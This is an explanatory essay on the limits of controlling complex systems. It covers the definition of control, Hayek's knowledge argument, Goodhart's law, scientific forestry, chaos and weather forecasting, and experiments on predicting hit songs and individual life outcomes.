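# Can complex systems be fully controlled? Arguments from interdependence and from Goodhart's law

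## What do these arguments claim?

Governments, companies and engineers try to steer economies, power grids, cities and ecosystems. Writers have long argued that this steering has limits that better instruments will not remove. One argument starts from what the person in charge cannot know, another from how effects spread between connected parts, and a third, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, from what happens to a measure once someone uses it for control. The writers come mostly from economics, sociology, engineering and cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), and more recently from artificial intelligence research. They disagree about how much these arguments prove, and much of the disagreement is about what "control" means.

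### Control

Soldiers use the word "control" for authority over subordinates, and control engineers use it for making an output behave as desired by manipulating an input. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, a definition meant to fit a schoolteacher or a political party as well as a power plant. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states, and it can be as vague as making good art. The outcome must also depend on somebody's action, so nobody controls the sunrise, which will happen anyway. Someone who plays the lottery honestly doesn't control whether they win, because no honest method wins reliably.

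Suppose a manager wants to keep an office within two degrees of 20°C. A thermometer measures the temperature, a thermostat compares the reading with the setting and switches the heater on or off, and the cycle repeats. Chin and colleagues call the steps of this control loop sensing, decision-making and intervention. They add three requirements. Somebody must be able to set the goal and change it when circumstances change. The heater must be strong enough, and the readings frequent enough, to cope with the weather, a condition that the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. And the parts must not work against each other, as they do in a company where one manager dismisses staff to cut costs while another hires staff to raise output.

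Feedback means using a system's observed state to choose the next action on it. A heater on a timer has no feedback, so it does not run longer on an unusually cold night, and the room gets too cold. But feedback does not guarantee control. A microphone in front of its own loudspeaker picks up the amplified sound, the amplifier makes it louder again, and the loop soon produces a howl. This happens because the rule "amplify whatever comes in" does not adjust for the sound that the amplifier itself adds to the room.

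A central bank runs the same kind of loop under much worse conditions. The Bank of England aims to keep consumer price inflation at 2%, mainly by setting one interest rate, Bank Rate. According to its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) of 5 November, inflation was 3.5% in September and was expected to reach about 5% by mid-2027, with energy prices still rising in the ninth month of a conflict in the Middle East. The rate-setting committee voted 8–1 to raise Bank Rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to 4%. The next monthly inflation figure was 3.6%, according to Euronews' *UK inflation rises to 3.6% as petrol and diesel prices climb* (2026).

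The Bank has no control over world energy prices, and its interest rate changes take time to affect inflation. In *Expectations, lags, and the transmission of monetary policy* (2023), a speech she gave as a member of the rate-setting committee, Catherine Mann noted that central bankers often put the delay at 18 to 24 months, though she thought this "folk wisdom" needed re-examining. If it is roughly right, the November rise will not have its full effect until 2028, well after the forecast peak. The Bank also warned in its report that five years of high inflation may have made companies readier to raise prices and households readier to bargain for higher pay. If so, the same energy shock would raise inflation more now than it once did.

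According to Chin and colleagues, we can't say whether the Bank controls inflation until we specify who is trying to control what, and at what level. A delivery company that loses one truck can send another and still deliver the parcels, but it loses control of deliveries altogether if an earthquake stops most of its drivers. If a driver steals his load, the company has lost control of one of its goals, while the driver is in control of his. Similarly, the Bank could have very little control over inflation in 2027 and a fair amount over inflation in 2028.

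Some theorists would drop the word "control". Watson and Brezovec, whose 2025 work Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that an outsider can only "perturb" a social system, never command it, and recommend "attunement" to the system's own logic. Chin and colleagues reply that observing how a system operates and shaping its conditions is very close to what they mean by control, so the dispute is largely about framing. This seems right, but it also shows how much the meaning of control depends on the words "plausibly" and "reliably". Chin and colleagues leave both to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so a person who sets easy goals will count as in control. Two economists could agree on every fact about the Bank of England and still disagree about whether it controls inflation, because one requires 2% every month and the other requires an average of 2% over ten years.

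Full control, or mastery, is a far more demanding standard: control of every outcome one cares about, with no unforeseen effects that matter.

### Complex systems, goals and proxies

Researchers have no agreed definition of a complex system. Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011), in *What is a complex system?*, reviewed the attempts and argued that some of the features scientists usually list are neither necessary nor sufficient. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, gave a rough description in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that is still useful. He described a complex system as a large number of parts that "interact in a nonsimple way", so in practice one cannot infer the behaviour of the whole from the parts taken singly. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, place such systems between the predictable movements of a mechanical clock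 and the unpredictable outcome of a dice roll.

Interdependence means that the state of one part depends on the states of others. Interdependence alone does not make a system complex, since the wheels of a clock are interdependent too. Road traffic is both interdependent and complex. A new road can slow a whole network down, an effect transport researchers call Braess's paradox. This happens when each driver takes the route that looks quickest, and the routes they choose once the new road opens make everyone's journey longer. A planner who looked only at the capacity of each road would expect the new road to speed traffic up.

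The last two terms are goal and proxy. The goal is what the controller wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the goal. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the usual reason for relying on a proxy, that the exact goal is often hard to specify and measure, while something that seems to go along with it is easy. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a delivery company wants parcels to reach its customers and pays drivers a bonus for scanning barcodes at the right address, so a driver can earn the bonus by scanning the barcode and keeping the parcel.

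### The three arguments in outline

According to the argument from knowledge, a planner who wants a particular result in an economy would need facts about the circumstances of millions of people, which no single mind can collect. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1974) concluded that "mastery of the events" is therefore impossible and that economists can predict only general patterns.

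The argument from interdependence is that an action on one part of a system affects other parts, which then act back on the first. These connections can damp a disturbance or amplify it. Xu and colleagues point out that one may know the statistical pattern of responses without being able to predict the size of the response to any single push. Where the parts are tightly coupled, with no slack between them, one failure can set off the next before an operator has time to intervene.

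Goodhart's law is the claim that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. A controller who cannot observe the goal relies on a proxy and assumes the two will remain correlated, but acting on the proxy may itself break the correlation.

In all three arguments, the system responds in some way that the controller's model leaves out. The response may depend on local circumstances that only the people on the spot know, on drivers' choices of route, or on a delivery driver's interest in his bonus. This description fits Goodhart's law least well, because some versions of the law involve no response. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height and skill are imperfectly correlated, so the tallest candidates will on average be less skilled than their height suggests,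 even if no one has tried to fool the selectors.

The arguments can be distinguished more usefully by what would solve the problem each one describes. Hayek thought the difficulty lay in ascertaining all the facts, and that if someone could do so, modern computers could derive a prediction easily enough. With interdependence, a controller who knows every part perfectly can still fail, but a better model of the connections helps. For example, Xu and colleagues note that planners who understand Braess's paradox can identify the roads responsible and, under certain conditions, get more traffic through the network by closing them. With Goodhart's law, collecting more of the same data may not help at all, because the data come from a time when nobody was acting on the proxy. The controller would need a model of how people will respond to the rule itself.

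### A short chronology

The modern discussion began in 1936 with the sociologist Robert Merton's paper on the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action. Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics with a book in 1948, Ashby's law of requisite variety followed in 1956, and Simon's essay on complexity came out in 1962.

The argument about measures took shape around 1970. The psychologist Donald Campbell had warned by 1969 that indicators become corrupt when officials base decisions on them. Hayek used his Nobel lecture, at a time of accelerating inflation, to tell economists that they had "made a mess of things". Goodhart made his remark only months later, in a 1975 article on British monetary policy. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships observed under an old policy are a poor guide to the effects of a new one. The sociologist Charles Perrow drew attention to interdependence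 in 1984 with a book on accidents in tightly coupled technologies.

Much of the recent work on Goodhart's law comes from AI researchers, who study programs that may optimise a proxy much harder than a person would. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four mechanisms. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats it as a problem in probability and finds that its effect can depend heavily on how the goal is related to the gap between goal and proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a principled limit on how hard anyone should optimise general-purpose AI systems. A July 2026 paper by Chin and colleagues returns to the older cybernetic question of what a controller needs.

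### How strong is the conclusion?

"Complex systems cannot be controlled" could mean any of the following:

(a) No one can guarantee every outcome.

(b) Attempts at control usually miss their aim.

(c) Attempts at control usually make things worse.

Chin and colleagues assert (a), denying that anyone can have "absolute control", by which they mean being certain to set goals and achieve them. They argue that no goal is certain to be achieved, no control loop is certain to run without a fault, no system can respond effectively to every possible disturbance, and anyone who works through other people gives them some control. They also think that people and institutions are often in control in the ordinary, imperfect sense, so they do not take (a) to imply (b). Hayek went further and asserted a version of (c), limited to attempts at complete control. He warned that acting as if we could shape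 society entirely to our liking "is likely to make us do much harm". He still saw a use for more modest intervention, which he compared to gardening.

The office heating shows how the three claims differ. No one can guarantee 20°C, because a power cut or a freak blizzard could always prevent it, so (a) is true. But if the heating keeps the office within two degrees of that on nearly every working day, (b) is false. Now suppose the manager had bought a heater too small for the building, and the office reaches only 16°C on most winter days. The attempt at control usually misses its aim, so (b) is true. But without the heater the office would be close to freezing, so the staff are better off for the attempt, and (c) is false.

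Nor does (c) imply (b). A heater can hold the office at exactly 20°C, as intended, and still do great harm by leaking carbon monoxide. This matters especially for Goodhart's law, because a controller who steers by a proxy may hit the target every time and still do harm.

The claims also need different evidence. A general argument, or even a theorem, might establish (a). Because (b) and (c) include the word "usually", they are claims about frequency, and testing them requires a fair sample of attempts rather than a collection of famous failures. For (b), one can at least compare results with stated aims. For example, inflation of 3.6% misses a 2% target, if one month is the right period to judge. For (c), one has to know what would have happened without the attempt. No one can observe what British inflation would have been in 2028 if the Bank of England had left its rate alone in November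 2026. Economists can only estimate it, using models with the kind of gaps that all three arguments are about.

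## Why might a planner never know enough?

A planner's model can have gaps for different reasons, and more research would fill only some of them. In his 1936 paper, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", Robert Merton listed five reasons why actions have effects that people do not foresee.

Ignorance is the obvious reason plans go wrong. In the late 1950s doctors prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness without knowing that it damaged the foetus. Merton added that finding things out takes time and effort, so people often act before learning all they could. He also listed error as a cause, by which he mostly meant the habit of assuming that what worked last time will work again. Pig farmers make this mistake when they all respond to a high pork price by breeding more pigs and so flood the market.

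Merton's phrase "imperious immediacy of interest" describes people who want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider other consequences, like a government that prints money to pay for a war and gives little thought to inflation. Basic values can have a similar effect when people feel bound to act in a certain way whatever follows. Merton took an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which Protestants who worked hard and lived frugally out of religious duty grew rich, and their wealth then undermined their frugality. Lastly, making a prediction public can keep it from coming true. Marx forecast that workers would become steadily poorer. In Merton's account, socialists spread the message, workers organised and bargained collectively, and this slowed the trend Marx had predicted.

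Better information would help with ignorance and error. It would do little to help someone who doesn't want to look, or to prevent self-defeating predictions, which arise from how people respond to the information itself. Merton also warned that unanticipated effects need not be bad. He added that it is hard to establish afterwards what anyone intended, and gave the example of a rider who fell off his horse and said he was simply dismounting.

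Merton's list does not rule out a planner diligent enough to overcome ignorance. Hayek thought that no planner, however diligent, could know enough to run an economy.

### Hayek's argument

Hayek developed his argument over some thirty years, mainly in an article of 1945, an essay of 1964 called "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" and the Nobel lecture of 1974. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

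1. The facts that matter are scattered among millions of people, and many of them cannot go into statistics.
2. The outcome depends on these particular facts and on how people are connected, so averages cannot stand in for them.
3. Economists can therefore predict the general pattern of events, but not particular events.
4. Anyone who wants to bring about particular results throughout an economy would need particular predictions, so "mastery of the events" is out of reach.

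The scattered facts that Hayek described in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) were often ordinary ones. A shipper knows which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty, an estate agent knows what is for sale this week, and someone in a factory knows that a machine is idle. A statistician has to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Later writers often call such knowledge "tacit", the philosopher Michael Polanyi's word for what people know but cannot fully put into words. Hayek did not use the word in the article, and most of his examples are facts that the people who knew them could state if asked in time. The difference matters for computers, which can collect facts more easily than skills.

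Hayek argued that markets cope with scattered knowledge because prices summarise it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, its users economise or switch to substitutes, and the makers of the substitutes adjust in turn, though hardly any of these people need to know about the closure. He called this a "marvel", but granted that the adjustments are probably never perfect. He also argued that people on the spot keep national totals fairly stable by making new arrangements every day, with "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver", so the stability that planners point to does not show that the totals are easy to plan.

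The second step depends on the distinction between unorganised and organised complexity, which Hayek took from the mathematician Warren Weaver. A gas is an example of unorganised complexity. A physicist can predict its pressure without following a single molecule, because averages are enough. In organised complexity, the way the parts are connected matters too, so predicting a particular event requires full information about each part. Hayek's example was a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the score, but nobody can find these things out. A spectator can still soon tell which game it is and what sort of moves to expect.

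Hayek called this kind of forecast a pattern prediction. His best example, in the 1964 essay, was Darwin's theory of evolution. Biologists cannot use it to predict which species will appear next, but it rules some things out. If horses began to give birth to winged foals, biologists would have to abandon the theory.

*Lesser Degrees of Explanation* adds that, by Hayek's reasoning, a theory of a complex system may leave out so much that even complete data would not yield a full explanation. If so, Hayek was too optimistic when he told his Nobel audience that prediction should be easy once someone knew all the facts.

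But the argument also weakens Hayek's own case against full-employment policies. If economists know too little to plan employment, they may also know too little to be sure that trying to plan it made things worse. In 1974 Hayek blamed these policies for drawing workers into jobs that could last only while inflation continued, and he thought they had probably made large-scale unemployment inevitable. Yet he conceded that economists could never measure how far actual wages were from those at which everyone would find work, and so could not test his theory statistically. An introduction to a reprint of his lecture quotes his 1955 warning that theories of this kind are hard to disprove, with no safeguards "even against sheer quackery". Unemployment did rise sharply when governments brought inflation down in the early 1980s, but rival theories predicted that as well.

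### The craftsman and the gardener

Hayek wanted policymakers to work like gardeners rather than craftsmen. A craftsman decides the shape of every part of a bowl. A gardener cannot make a leaf, but can provide soil, water and shade. For this, pattern predictions are enough. The gardener knows roughly what a healthy tomato plant looks like without knowing where each tomato will hang.

Hayek favoured general rules, announced in advance, within which people make their own plans. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he accepted sanitary regulations, limits on working hours, bans on poisonous substances and a guaranteed minimum of food, shelter and clothing. *F.A. Hayek, Complexity Pioneer* therefore interprets him as objecting to interventions meant to transform the whole system.

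The comparison doesn't help much in sorting the many policies in between, since gardeners also prune, weed and pull plants out. Hayek and Milton Friedman, for example, shared much of their outlook, including a distrust of planners' knowledge, but disagreed about whether the state should supply money. Hayek proposed in 1976 to end the state's monopoly of money, while Friedman wanted a central bank that increased the money supply at a fixed rate.

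### Knowledge that does not exist yet

The philosopher Karl Popper, a friend of Hayek's, pointed to facts that no survey could gather because nobody has discovered them yet. He was arguing against historicism, the belief that history follows laws towards a definite end, so that a social scientist could forecast it much as an astronomer forecasts eclipses. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his refutation from the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. According to Popper, the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and we cannot predict that growth scientifically because we cannot "anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". So we cannot predict the course of history. He later published what he considered a proof of the middle step, arguing that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

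Popper limited his conclusion to developments that depend on new knowledge. Even then, one can predict that a discovery will come without knowing what it will be. A health ministry, for example, can budget for flu vaccines five years ahead, although nobody knows which strains they will have to contain. Popper also left room for conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen", which are mostly what a policymaker needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he thought astronomers can make unconditional predictions only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, unlike any modern society. His argument does not establish how far ahead anyone can predict in practice, which has to be measured.

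Popper argued that utopian planners, who try to remake a whole society to a blueprint, change so many things at once that they cannot tell which change had which effect, and end up improvising. He preferred piecemeal reform, in which reformers change one institution at a time to deal with a specific evil such as unemployment, then look at the results and adjust.

Popper also thought that utopian planning makes planners more ignorant over time, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. People do not behave as the blueprint requires, so the planners try to change them, which takes enormous power. Citizens are then afraid to criticise the government, and the planners lose the reports of failure that they most need. This seems to me the most useful part of the case, because it explains how a well-informed planner can become badly informed.

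But the two kinds of reform are hard to tell apart while they are happening. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Popper, writing in the 1940s, classed at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal.

### The spruce forests

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that officials cannot tax or manage what they cannot count, so states rearrange the world to make it "legible", or simple enough to record and administer from an office. His opening example, a well-known case study of a planner's ignorance, is the scientific forestry that developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800.

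The treasuries wanted a steady income from timber, so foresters first had to find out how much timber there was. In one method, assistants walked through the forest with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and hammered a nail into every trunk. They worked out the count from the nails left in the boxes. Foresters then used tables to convert the count into a volume of wood. Later they made the forest fit the tables by clearing the undergrowth and planting trees of the same age and a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows.

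The first crop was a great commercial success. But spruce takes around 80 years to mature, and the problems became clear only with the second crop, about a century after planting began. The uniform stands had disrupted the soil's nutrient cycle. Scott quotes a German forester, Richard Plochmann, who estimated that production fell by 20 to 30% after two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters eventually put out nesting boxes and ant colonies to replace the wildlife that had disappeared with the old forest.

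Forest historians have qualified this account. Many of the old woods were already in poor condition because villagers had grazed animals in them and raked up the leaf litter for centuries, and foresters chose conifers partly because they would grow on exhausted soil. Joachim Radkau has questioned whether the timber shortage that officials used to justify their reforms was as severe as they claimed. Richard Hölzl called his 2010 history of the reforms *Umkämpfte Wälder* ("contested forests"), and Scott himself acknowledged that villagers' resistance was one reason the forests never matched the plan. Some foresters also recognised the problem, and in 1886 Karl Gayer, a professor of forestry in Munich, published a book in favour of mixed forests.

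The yield figure compares later spruce with the first spruce crop, not with the forest it replaced. If the first crop produced 50% more timber than the old mixed forest, a 30% fall would still leave 5% more than before (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05). The treasury could have gained timber while the villagers lost their fodder and firewood. More recent growth records are also hard to interpret. In 2014 Hans Pretzsch and colleagues reported that spruce and beech stands on long-term plots in Central Europe were growing 10 to 30% faster than in 1960, which they attributed mainly to warmer temperatures and longer growing seasons.

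The Schumacher Center for a New Economics holds that Scott's book supports Hayek's case against central planning, despite Scott's efforts to distance himself from Hayek. The forest only partly fits that reading. Villagers knew things about their woods that the tables left out. But no villager knew what a century of spruce would do to the soil, and the botanist Albert Bernhard Frank described the partnership between tree roots and fungi only in 1885. This was knowledge that nobody had, as in Popper's argument, rather than knowledge scattered among many people. Market prices would not have supplied it, since a private landowner in 1800 had much the same reason to plant spruce as the king of Prussia, given the price of spruce timber.

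### Can computers supply the knowledge?

In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that planners without market prices could not work out how best to use a society's resources. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist and socialist, replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the equations for these prices in less than a second.

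In 1942, Hayek left himself open to this reply by arguing that social events depend on too many variables for a human mind to handle. The introduction to the reprint of his lecture calls this early version naive and says that information technology has made it no longer convincing. His later version, about finding the facts, does not depend on how hard the calculations are.

Computing a plan is still difficult. In 2012 the statistician Cosma Shalizi considered linear programming, a standard method for finding the best plan under given constraints. Soviet planners had distinguished about 12 million products, and he generously assumed that a computer could solve a problem of that size in one second. With the methods he considered, the time needed grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5. A planner who treats the same product in different places as different products soon has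 a thousand times as many variables, and solving that problem would take 1000^3.5 seconds, or about 1,000 years. The socialist writers Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell had already argued, in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), that planners could take shortcuts, because each product needs only a small number of direct inputs. The case for planning is stronger on this point, because planners don't need a perfect plan and Hayek never claimed that markets produce one.

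In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski point out that giant retailers already plan internally on the scale of a national economy. But Walmart buys and sells at prices formed in outside markets, and it can go bankrupt if it plans badly. In "AI's Use of Knowledge in Society" (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI can turn local knowledge into a form that others can use, and can process far more of it, which weakens the case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. By contrast, Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela argued in 2023 that much of the relevant knowledge comes into being only when people trade, so a computer can't collect it beforehand. For example, a family may not know what a larger flat is worth to them until they have to decide what to give up for it.

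AI seems to answer much of Hayek's 1945 article. The shipper's half-empty steamer is now recorded in a database, and a program trained on recordings of skilled work can learn some of what the worker could not explain. AI helps less when people have not yet made up their minds, or when a factory manager hides spare capacity for fear of a higher quota. Popper explicitly applied his argument to calculating machines, and if AI speeds up discovery, more of the future will depend on things that nobody knows yet. Companies can also use AI to change their prices and products faster, which gives the planner more to predict.

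### Steering without knowing everything

Even if every step of Hayek's argument is right, it shows only that nobody can choose all the particular results. It would show that nobody can steer only if steering required all the particular facts, and Hayek's own tin example suggests that it doesn't. Suppose a government wants its country to use 10% less tin. It taxes tin, and each user decides whether to use less, switch to aluminium or pay the tax. If use has fallen by only 4% after a year, the government raises the tax. It can do this without knowing who cut back or how, just as a thermostat works without information about who opened the window.

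The government in this example has controlled tin use, in the ordinary sense of "controlled", but it is far from mastery because it cannot predict which canneries will close or what people will do with the aluminium. If it also cares about those outcomes, it needs either more knowledge or more taxes and subsidies, each with effects of its own.

The method also depends on seeing results soon enough to act on them. A government can check its tin figures every year and correct a mistake in the next budget. The Saxon foresters had to wait for a second crop of spruce to see their results, and by then the people who had chosen spruce were long dead.

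## How far can an interdependent system be predicted?

Anyone who has to wait decades for results, as the spruce planters did, must rely on a forecast. How long a forecast stays useful depends largely on how fast its small errors grow. In some interdependent systems they grow so fast that even a forecaster who knows the rules exactly can predict only a short way ahead.

### Sensitive dependence

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this problem around 1961. Most of his colleagues predicted tomorrow's weather as a weighted sum of features of today's, while a newer school simulated the equations for the flow of air. Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty* describes how Lorenz set out to compare the two approaches using a toy atmosphere with 12 variables, which he ran on a computer. By his own later account, he once restarted a run from the middle by typing in numbers from a printout, which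 gave three decimal places where the computer's memory held six. The new run stayed close to the old one at first, then drifted away until the two looked unrelated.

Lorenz's *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) uses only three equations to describe a layer of fluid heated from below. The fluid's circulation reverses direction at irregular intervals, although the heating is constant and nothing in the equations is random. Lorenz concluded that if a system like this stays within bounds but never repeats itself, two states "differing by imperceptible amounts" may end up very different. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions, and it is the central feature of chaos.

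A one-line rule is enough to produce it. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), do the same to the result, and so on. Biologists use rules of this form as simple models of an animal population, where x is the population as a share of the largest possible one and the factor (1 − x) represents overcrowding. Here are two populations that start one part in a million apart:

| Step | First population | Second population |
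|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

A field biologist could hardly tell the two populations apart at step 10, but at step 20 one is close to its maximum and the other has nearly collapsed.

The gap grows by a different factor at each step, but on average it doubles. To see why, we can write x as sin²(πm/2), where m is also between 0 and 1. The rule then doubles m if it is below ½ and otherwise replaces it with 2 − 2m. Either way, the gap between two nearby values of m doubles, as long as both are on the same side of ½. Lorenz used the same rule as an idealised version of his heated fluid, in which the height of each peak in one variable largely determines the height of the next.

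After n steps, then, an initial error ε has grown to about 2ⁿε. If a forecast stops being useful once the error reaches some size Δ, the forecaster has

n = log₂(Δ/ε)

steps before that happens. With an error of one in a million and Δ = 1, this comes to about 20 steps. Measuring the starting point a thousand times better gives about 30, so the extra precision buys only ten steps. Getting to 40 would take a measurement a million times better than the original one. In a real system whose errors double every D days, the horizon is D × log₂(Δ/ε) days, and every tenfold improvement in precision adds the same 3.3 doubling times, however good the instruments already are.

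The formula covers only errors in the starting point. A forecaster whose rule is slightly wrong also adds a new error at every step, and each of these grows the same way.

### The weather record

Lorenz wrote in 1963 that, as far as his results showed, the limit on forecasting real weather could be "a few days or a few centuries". In 1969 he gave a reason to think it might be short. Errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones such as storms, and they spread from small features to large ones. Suppose an error takes a day to spread from features 100 km across to features 200 km across, half a day to spread from 50 km to 100 km, a quarter of a day from 25 km to 50 km, and so on. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds two days, however small the original error was. If the atmosphere works like this, better instruments cannot extend forecasts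 beyond a fixed limit.

Forecasters have not reached such a limit yet. In 2019 Richard Alley, Kerry Emanuel and Fuqing Zhang reported in *Science* that a five-day forecast was as accurate as a one-day forecast had been in 1980, and that useful forecasts reached nine or ten days ahead. Satellites, faster computers and better ways of combining observations with models produced this gain of about four days in four decades. In the same year Zhang and other colleagues estimated that cutting the errors in the starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts of ordinary mid-latitude weather by up to five days. The logarithmic formula gives roughly the same figure if errors double every day and a half.

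AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. Lorenz had pointed out that someone could forecast his fluid from a chart of past peaks without knowing his equations, though the same growth of errors would limit the forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025, and reported that the AI model was up to 20% more accurate on some measures. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration introduced its own AI models that December. It said its AI ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, extended useful skill by 18 to 24 hours. At the old rate, that gain would have taken about a decade, but the agency was comparing the new system with its own earlier one, which had long trailed Europe's.

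Some researchers suspect that the limit is further off than Lorenz thought. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to work backwards from the weather that had occurred and find the starting conditions that would have given the best forecasts. Forecasts from those conditions kept some skill beyond 30 days. Nobody could have made them at the time, because the method uses the outcome to choose the starting point. AI models could also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that another one, Pangu-Weather, failed to reproduce the very fast growth of tiny errors that physics-based models show.

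### Hit songs

Small early differences can also grow among people who see each other's choices. Researchers normally cannot measure this because history happens only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), got around the problem by running several histories in parallel. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a site for teenagers. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and download it.

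The site assigned each participant at random to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social influence condition, they also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The site split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. A song's share of downloads in the independent condition served as a measure of its quality.

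Songs' popularity varied more between the eight worlds than between random subgroups of the independent listeners, so quality alone did not decide the hits. Popular songs also took a larger share of downloads in every world than they did among the independent listeners. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, in which the site listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", which ranked 26th of 48 in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

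Salganik and colleagues call this unpredictability inherent, meaning that no amount of knowledge about the songs or the market's participants would remove it. Their claim holds for knowledge about the listeners as a population. But someone who knew every listener's taste, and the order in which they would arrive, might have predicted each world's winner, as in Hayek's example of the ball game. The difference hardly matters to a record company, which will never have that information.

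The experiment probably understates the effect in real markets, which also have advertising, critics and friends who share songs. Expertise could still be useful, because a producer who could reliably pick out the ten best songs would avoid most of the flops.

### Individual lives

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict what happens to particular people. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) gave researchers data from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. The data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables on each, collected between the child's birth and age 9. Participants saw six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes included the child's grades, the family's material hardship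 and whether the family had faced eviction.

The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for a forecaster who always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one. The best of the 160 teams reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 makes the typical error only about 11% smaller than always guessing the average (√0.8 ≈ 0.89). A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best entries. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

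That convergence suggests that the method was not the main problem, and later work supports this. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same study to train up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. A few outcomes were far more predictable, among them the child's height (0.62) and the household's income (0.53). These outcomes change slowly or depend heavily on their own earlier values. The team did not try the newest kinds of model, including ones trained beforehand on many other tables of data.

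The data are a more likely cause of the poor predictions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that a poor score sets a bound on predictability only if the models are close to the best possible for the data and the data contain the information that matters. The Challenge had far more variables than families, so it did not clearly meet even the first condition.

To find out what the data had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They divide a forecaster's error into learning error and irreducible error. Learning error arises because the forecaster has too few cases to work out the average outcome for people with a given set of answers. Irreducible error is how much people with identical answers differ in their outcomes. Collecting more cases reduces only the learning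 error. Asking more questions reduces the irreducible error but makes the averages harder to learn, because fewer people share any given set of answers.

A boy the researchers call Charles was predicted to get grades of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but got 1.75. He attended an online school and that term worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement. A girl called Bella had a happy childhood, but after age 9 her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. No survey taken at age 9 could have recorded these later events. "Irreducible" therefore means irreducible for a forecaster with those data at that date. A survey at age 14 might have picked up Bella's troubles.

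A Dutch project has since tried to measure how much of the problem is due to chance. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Entrants first used a detailed survey, in which 1,382 people had known outcomes. Some then used government records covering nearly 6 million people. The organisers scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed births and wrongly predicted ones.

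The best survey model scored 0.76 and the best records model scored 0.59. The two scores are not directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey group, but the records model did no better when the organisers tested both models on the same people. A language model adapted to the records scored 0.57, slightly below a standard method. Adding more people beyond about 100,000 made little difference. The most useful information was whether people intended to have a child, which the survey asked about and the government records lacked. That information alone gave a score of 0.64.

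Sivak and colleagues then simulated a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and biological luck determine who has a child. Luck affects how long a couple takes to conceive, whether a pregnancy fails and whether contraception fails. A forecaster who knew everything except the luck would score between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey, depending mainly on how many births result from failed contraception. This kind of luck therefore rules out a perfect score of 1, but it does not explain why the best entrants scored only 0.76.

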